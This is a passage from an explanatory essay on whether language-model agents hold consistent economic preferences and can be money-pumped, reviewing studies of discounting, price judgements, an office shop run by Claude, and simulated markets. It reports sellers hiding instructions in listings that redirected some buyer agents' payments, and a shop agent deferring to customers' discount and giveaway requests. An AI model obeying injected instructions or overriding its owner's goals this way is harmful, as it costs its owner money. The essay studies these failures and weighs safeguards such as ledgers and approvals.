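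The Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) measures patience with a standard model of job search. Each day, an unemployed worker receives a benefit and a job offer at a random wage. A worker who accepts an offer keeps that wage permanently and stops searching. A patient worker holds out for a high wage, so the lowest wage a worker will accept reveals how heavily they discount the future.

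Suppose the benefit is $50 a day, and each offer is equally likely to be $100 or $200. Let δ be the daily discount factor. A worker is indifferent about accepting $100 if

100/(1 − δ) = 50 + δ × 150/(1 − δ)

The left side is the value of $100 every day from now on. The right side is today's benefit plus the discounted value of tomorrow's offer, which averages $150 a day. The solution is δ = 0.5, so a worker who turns down the $100 has a discount factor above 0.5.

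Cook and colleagues asked each model to accept or refuse a range of wages, and looked for a wage at which it switched from refusing to accepting. The larger models usually had such a wage, apart from occasional errors, while the smallest, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost every wage. The average daily discount factors were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8. Even a factor of 0.8 makes a dollar ten days away worth only 11 cents now, which implies far less patience than usual estimates for people.

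Impatience alone does not make an agent exploitable, because an exponential discounter keeps to its plans whatever its discount factor. The method fits one constant discount factor to each set of answers, so it cannot detect present bias. Each answer also concerns a single offer, and the method does not test whether a model that would refuse $150 today would still refuse it after a week of worse offers in the same search.

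Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a permanent wage below the unemployment benefit. If the benefit is $50 a day, a job at $40 leaves the worker $10 a day worse off than refusing every offer, whatever the later offers are. Accepting that one offer guarantees a loss on paper, even if the agent never changes its mind. The models may have accepted such offers because they read the question carelessly, and they had no money at stake. The reason doesn't matter to an exploiter, but these choices suggest poor understanding more than inconsistent preferences.

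### Answers that depend on the question

The same paper shows how much a model's apparent patience depends on the description of the problem. In one version, the models decided whether to sell a financial asset that paid a regular dividend, a problem mathematically identical to the job search. Compared with that version, the job-search description raised the estimated discount factor by 0.46 for Mistral Small 3.1 and by 0.24 for Gemma 3, but lowered it by 0.38 for Phi 4. Some models recognized the job search as a textbook problem, so they may have recalled the textbook answer there and worked out their answer in the asset version.

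The prices a model gives can also change with the question. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave models a description of a person's tastes and had them estimate what that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $400 for a room listed at $300, and up to $500 for a room listed at $450. The first room costs $100 less than the person would pay and the second $50 less, so the second would have to be $50 cheaper to be equally attractive. The researchers also had the models estimate this price change directly. They put each question to each model 15 times and compared the average answers.

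| Model | Typical error for hotels, using the best single set of values | Direct comparison differs from separate prices | Preferred offer reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $109 | 41 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $104 | 37 of 48 | 4 of 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | $106 | 40 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $128 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $198 | 42 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $247 | 20 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

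The last two columns include only differences and reversals too large to explain by chance. The errors were 1.6 to 6.1 percent of the typical price for flights and apartments, and 18.9 to 44.9 percent for hotels. Qwen had the largest error for hotels but the fewest detectable differences, perhaps because its answers varied more between calls.

This kind of inconsistency can allow a money pump even if the agent always ranks the options in the same order. Ford and colleagues also compared direct judgements with the sum of two smaller steps, and the two often disagreed. Suppose an agent would pay $15 to exchange room A for room M and another $15 to exchange M for B, but considers B only $10 better than A when it compares them directly. A trader can sell it the two exchanges for $30, then pay it $10 to swap B for A. The agent then has its original room back and is $20 poorer, although it ranked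 B above A throughout.

A travel agent that spent a customer's money based on such judgements could be exploited, but only if it treated each offer separately. The models in the study answered each question without seeing the others. An agent with a record of its own trades could notice it was about to return to room A with less money. A trader also has to deal with single answers, which vary more than the averages. Ford and colleagues point out that people are inconsistent about prices too, and their study does not show whether the models are less consistent.

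Of the studies described here, theirs includes the most capable models. It shows that newer models can still give conflicting prices, though the three commercial ones made smaller errors on hotels than the other three.

Reasoning before answering may help with some of these problems. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested models on the four axioms of expected utility and found that models that reasoned first satisfied them more often. But in the job search, the two versions of Phi 4 trained to reason made more errors than the ordinary version. The tasks are too different to settle whether reasoning makes preferences steadier in general.

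One of the reasoning models, Qwen3-4B, usually chose the gamble with the higher expected value when it knew the probabilities, but it strongly preferred a bet with a known 50 percent chance of winning to one with an unknown chance. Elga and Gustafsson's money pump exploits this preference, but only in an agent that would pay to keep the bet it prefers. Tak and colleagues measured how often the model chose the known bet, but not how much it would pay for it. A model that always breaks ties in favour of known chances could choose the known bet just as often without being willing to pay anything for it.

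Tak and colleagues also found that telling a model to feel mild fear made it refuse every gamble. An exploiter who could choose which emotion an agent was told to feel before each offer could make it switch between safe and risky options without giving it any information. The effect might be weaker within a single conversation, however, because the earlier text would still be in the agent's context.

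If preferences vary with the question, a questionnaire may be a poor guide to what an agent will do. Abels and colleagues gave their agents 15 sets of choices that economists use to measure concern for others and for the environment. The preferences estimated from these choices did not consistently predict what the same agents did in the games. Choices in one game were better predictors of choices in another. An exploiter would therefore probably learn more from watching an agent trade than from asking what it values.

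### Plans on record and trades that cost something

None of these studies asked an agent for a plan, let time pass and then compared the plan with what the agent did. The marshmallow task could be changed to do this. Before the first step, each agent would say whether it intended to wait, and it would be able to see its answer throughout the task. A second group would state no intention, in case stating one makes an agent more likely to keep to it. Researchers could then distinguish agents that never intended to wait from those that changed their plans.

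An agent that breaks its plan can be exploited only if it also accepts trades that give it a sure loss. The translator's problem would be a suitable test of this. The agent would have a budget that counted towards its success at the task, would know about both swaps and their $50 fees from the start, and would be free to decline them. It would also have to do the first half of the job between the two offers, because a change of preference caused by the work may not appear if the second offer immediately follows the first.

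Researchers would still need to distinguish random errors from a real reversal. Suppose an agent mistakenly accepts any given bad offer 5 percent of the time. If these errors are independent, it will accept both swaps in only 0.25 percent of runs. An agent that accepted both in 20 percent of runs would be doing something more systematic. Varying the wording and order of the options would help show whether the agent was responding to the trades or to how the researchers presented them.

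## Whether language-model agents have been exploited through offers

Language-model agents have run a shop, haggled over second-hand goods and traded in simulated markets, and some have lost money. Such a loss counts as a money pump only if the agent had the same information as the other party, was free to refuse, and accepted a series of offers that left it worse off than if it had refused them all. Attributing the loss to dynamic inconsistency also requires showing that the agent's ranking of its options changed between offers even though it had learned nothing relevant.

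### Five explanations for one loss

Suppose a shop agent sells a mug for $10 on Monday and buys it back from the same customer for $15 on Tuesday, leaving it with the same mug and $5 less. The agent may really have valued the mug at less than $10 on Monday and more than $15 on Tuesday. Alternatively, the customer may have lied to it about what collectors will pay, or it may have misread Monday's price as $20. It may also agree to whatever customers ask, or accept one bad offer in 50 for no particular reason.

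A researcher could separate these explanations by removing the lie, telling the agent that only profit counts, showing it Monday's receipt and repeating the test a few hundred times. If the agent still reliably bought the mug back at a loss, inconsistent valuation would be a more likely cause. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026) check for poor reasoning in *EconEvals*. When they measure how a model trades off two goals, they also give it the same or a very similar task with one clear goal. If the model can't do that task well, its choices between the two goals are weak evidence of its preferences. Newer models generally scored higher on this check and also chose more coherently.

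Deference is harder to classify, because an agent that wants satisfied customers may have got what it wanted. The owner still loses $5, but the agent's preferences may be consistent.

### A shop that gave things away

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent had instructions to make a profit, and it chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave.

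They talked it into handing out numerous discount codes, and many of them then got it to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When metal cubes became fashionable in the office, it quoted prices without research and sold some cubes below cost. A large purchase of cubes, later sold at a loss, caused the sharpest fall in the shop's net worth. Anthropic plots the shop's net worth over time but does not state a total loss.

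The shop would have done better to refuse to give away the cube, but giving it away took only one request and no change of mind. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to agree, which would be deference. The sales below cost seem to come from not checking prices. The agent also passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, which is a missed gain rather than exploitation by Gustafsson's standard.

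One episode looks more like dynamic inconsistency. An employee questioned whether it made sense to offer Anthropic staff a 25 percent discount when they made up 99 percent of the customers. The agent announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It may have lost track of its plan, because the shop's history was too long for the model to process at once and the agent relied on notes. Customers may also have asked for discounts again, and the agent may have agreed as it had before.

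Even if the agent's ranking did reverse, customers did not need the reversal to profit, because a shop that had never planned to stop giving discounts would have lost as much. In a money pump, a customer would profit from the reversal itself, and Anthropic reports no case like this. For example, a customer could buy a $20 item for $15 during the discount, then return it for $20 once the shop had abolished discounts and was refunding at list price. He would make $5 each time the shop repeated this cycle.

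### A manager who usually agreed

A second report under the same title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers later rounds with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The shopkeeper could now see what each item had cost, look up prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It also had a manager, another agent built on the same model, whose rules forbade profit margins below 50 percent and required it to approve every financial decision.

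After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 percent and the number of giveaways halved. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic notes that both meant giving up the revenue entirely. The manager turned down over 100 of the shopkeeper's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Its rules were a commitment that the shopkeeper could usually escape by asking. Unlike the guide, who charged for the key to his padlock, the manager charged nothing for these exceptions.

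Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the manager, and gives more credit to procedures that made the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before answering. Employees had also begun to tire of pressing for deals. Because so much changed at once, the better results do not show that the agent's preferences had become steadier.

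Some of the remaining failures fit other explanations. One employee convinced the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the manager. If the claim was false, this was deception. Another employee proposed a contract that would fix the January price of 400 pounds of onions at $0.65 a pound. If the market price was higher, the shop would pay the difference, and if it was lower, the customer would. The manager's research had found prices between $0.50 and $0.80, so within that range the shop could have gained or lost up to $60, which made the contract a gamble rather than a sure loss. The two agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The manager then cancelled the plan because it had learned something new.

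Anthropic also handed the shop over to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who found their own ways to get free items.

### The first seller to reply

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which agents acted for both buyers and sellers. Each buyer wanted one to three items, such as dishes or building services, from a business that also met one or two other requirements, such as outdoor seating. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A buyer's gain was

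utility = value × fit − price

where fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise. The value was twice the average price of the items, so someone who wanted $20 worth of food gained $20 from the right meal at that price and lost $20 on a meal that missed one requirement.

Buyers chose the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model, and almost never chose the third. A buyer who takes the first suitable meal at $22 when another restaurant would have charged $18 pays $4 more than necessary, but is still $18 better off than if he had bought nothing. A purchase that misses a requirement does leave the buyer worse off, but he could have avoided it by asking the right question. Neither case requires the agent to reverse its ranking of two options, and a buyer who settles for the first proposal never considers a later one to switch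 to.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, restaurant customers' total gain fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that talking to more unsuitable businesses fills the agent's context and makes poor early proposals more likely.

They also let sellers lie. Some claimed awards they had not won, and others hid instructions to the buyer's agent in their descriptions. The hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller models to send every payment to the dishonest seller, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These losses can be severe, but they come from deception. The market was also static, so no seller could make a customer a second offer based on the first deal.

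### Haggling and repeated trading

In December 2025, Claude agents bargained over real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking the employees to approve any of them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) also describes parallel versions in which some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sold for $2.68 more than Haiku and paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38 in one version, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65 in another.

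A seller who gets $38 instead of $65 for a bicycle she wants to get rid of is probably still better off than if she had kept it. A money pump needs a price gap like this one, but here the two prices came from different models in separate markets, not from one agent that changed its mind. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agents had learned what people wanted from interviews of less than ten minutes, so missing information more likely explains the purchase than unstable preferences.

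Those bargains were one-off, but in *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) agents traded with each other repeatedly. Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and the market ran for 30 periods. Cash earned 5 percent interest per period. Each share paid 0.4 or 1 per period with equal probability, and the experimenters bought it back for 14 at the end. All traders knew these rules. At a price of 14, a share's average dividend of 0.7 equals the interest on the same amount of cash.

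In three of these markets, four copies of each of six models traded with one another. The average final portfolio, 678.78, is also what each agent would have averaged without any trading, because the agents started with the same amounts and trading only moved cash and shares between them.

| Model | Average final portfolio | Compared with never trading |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 24.11 | 689.56 | +10.78 |
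| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 688.49 | +9.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 680.36 | +1.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | 674.42 | −4.36 |
| GPT-4o | 671.36 | −7.42 |
| Grok-2 | 668.51 | −10.27 |

Three of the models would have done better to refuse every trade, but the largest loss was only 1.5 percent. There were three markets, and one had a price bubble, so luck or a poor estimate of the shares' value could explain such small differences. Henning and colleagues also found no extreme winners, which might have appeared if some agent had discovered how to money-pump the others.

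### Suggestions that change a choice

*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, tested whether small changes in presentation affect what agents choose. An earlier version, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), gives detailed results for eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-Mini. Each model chose one of several baskets, which held different, hidden numbers of prizes. Revealing a number cost 2 points in most versions of the game. Thirty points were worth one cent, so an average basket of 150 points was worth five cents.

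When the game marked one basket as the default, people chose it 88 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent when it was not marked. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-Mini chose the default almost every time. This usually helped them, because the default was the basket with the most prizes. GPT-4o Mini's average score rose from 142.95 to 179.54 points.

GPT-4o Mini's score without the default comes closer to meeting the criterion than anything that happened in the shop. The model could choose whether to give up points to reveal a number, and it knew how many points that would take. It revealed so many numbers that it finished about 7 points below the 150 it could have expected by revealing none and picking at random. It therefore accepted a series of offers that left it worse off, on average, than refusing them all. But the loss was not certain, since a revealed number can point to a better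 basket. There is also no sign that the model changed its preferences between reveals, and it seems instead to have misjudged what the information was worth.

Another version resembles the first half of a money pump. After the agent had chosen one of five baskets, the game suggested a sixth and revealed its largest number for free. People switched 34 percent of the time. Most models switched more often, although Gemini 1.5 Flash and o3-Mini switched less. The models sometimes gave up their first basket for a worse one, but they may still have had good reason to switch, because the revealed number was new information. In one of the paper's examples, the suggested basket contains eight prizes worth 19 points each, which guarantees at least 152 points, more than an average basket is worth.

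To complete the pump, the game would then have to suggest switching back for a small fee, without revealing anything more. An agent that followed every suggestion would pay to return to the basket it first chose. In the published study, Cherep and colleagues report that recent reasoning models can be about as sensitive to such cues as people are, but only in some configurations and using substantial computation.

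### No complete money pump so far

A limited literature search in October 2026 found no experiment that runs a complete money pump against a language-model agent. No study described here tests whether an agent will buy a commitment and then pay to be released from it. Such experiments may exist, including unpublished ones run by companies.

Related results suggest which pumps might work. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose between investments with a single token, the smallest unit of text they produce, and their choices rarely formed cycles across separate menus. Pumps for cyclic preferences might therefore seldom succeed, though models may choose differently when they reason at length. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that larger and more advanced models give more human-like answers to questions about preferences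 but often rational answers to questions about beliefs. If those human-like preferences include the common-ratio effect, someone trying to exploit a model might do better with the lottery tickets that pump this effect than with a dynamic Dutch book.

An owner can also look for signs that an agent is exploitable without staging an attack, by applying the total money pump of Lanier and colleagues to a record of the agent's purchases and their prices.

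### Copies, lost context and spending limits

Someone who wants to exploit a person has to practise on other people, but an exploiter with access to the model behind a shopping agent can test a thousand versions of an offer on his own copies and use the best one on a customer's agent. He may then be able to predict the agent's response better than the agent can. The owner loses just as much money to such an exploiter, but by Gustafsson's conditions the loss is weaker evidence that the agent is irrational.

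An exploiter who can approach many copies can also profit from rare errors, as long as refusals cost him little. If each of 10,000 agents has an independent 5 percent chance of mistakenly accepting each of the translator's two swaps, he can expect 25 of them to accept both and pay the full $100 for nothing.

An exploiter can also make each offer in a separate conversation, so that the agent doesn't notice that its trades are leading back to where it started. Notes help only if the agent writes down the right things and reads them later. A ledger kept by ordinary software would be more reliable, especially if the software blocked any trade that returned the agent to an earlier holding with less money. The cost figures that Anthropic gave its shopkeeper in the second phase are a simple version of such a record.

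Spending limits cap losses but do not prevent them. With a limit of $100 a day, an agent that loses $20 per cycle can complete five cycles a day. An owner who runs 50 copies of it, each with its own limit, could lose $5,000 a day.

Bansal and colleagues recommend that people keep control of critical actions, particularly in high-stakes transactions. Anthropic's second-phase shopkeeper had to check with a human before it bought anything. But a person who sees only the latest request may approve every trade in a money pump, so the approver also needs to see the earlier trades and the total fees. An approver built on the same model may share the agent's weaknesses, as the shop's manager did.

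Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed "mandates" to authorize payments by agents. If the translator's agent had a mandate that capped fees at $50 for the whole job, it could pay for the first swap but not the second, unless it asked its owner for another $50.
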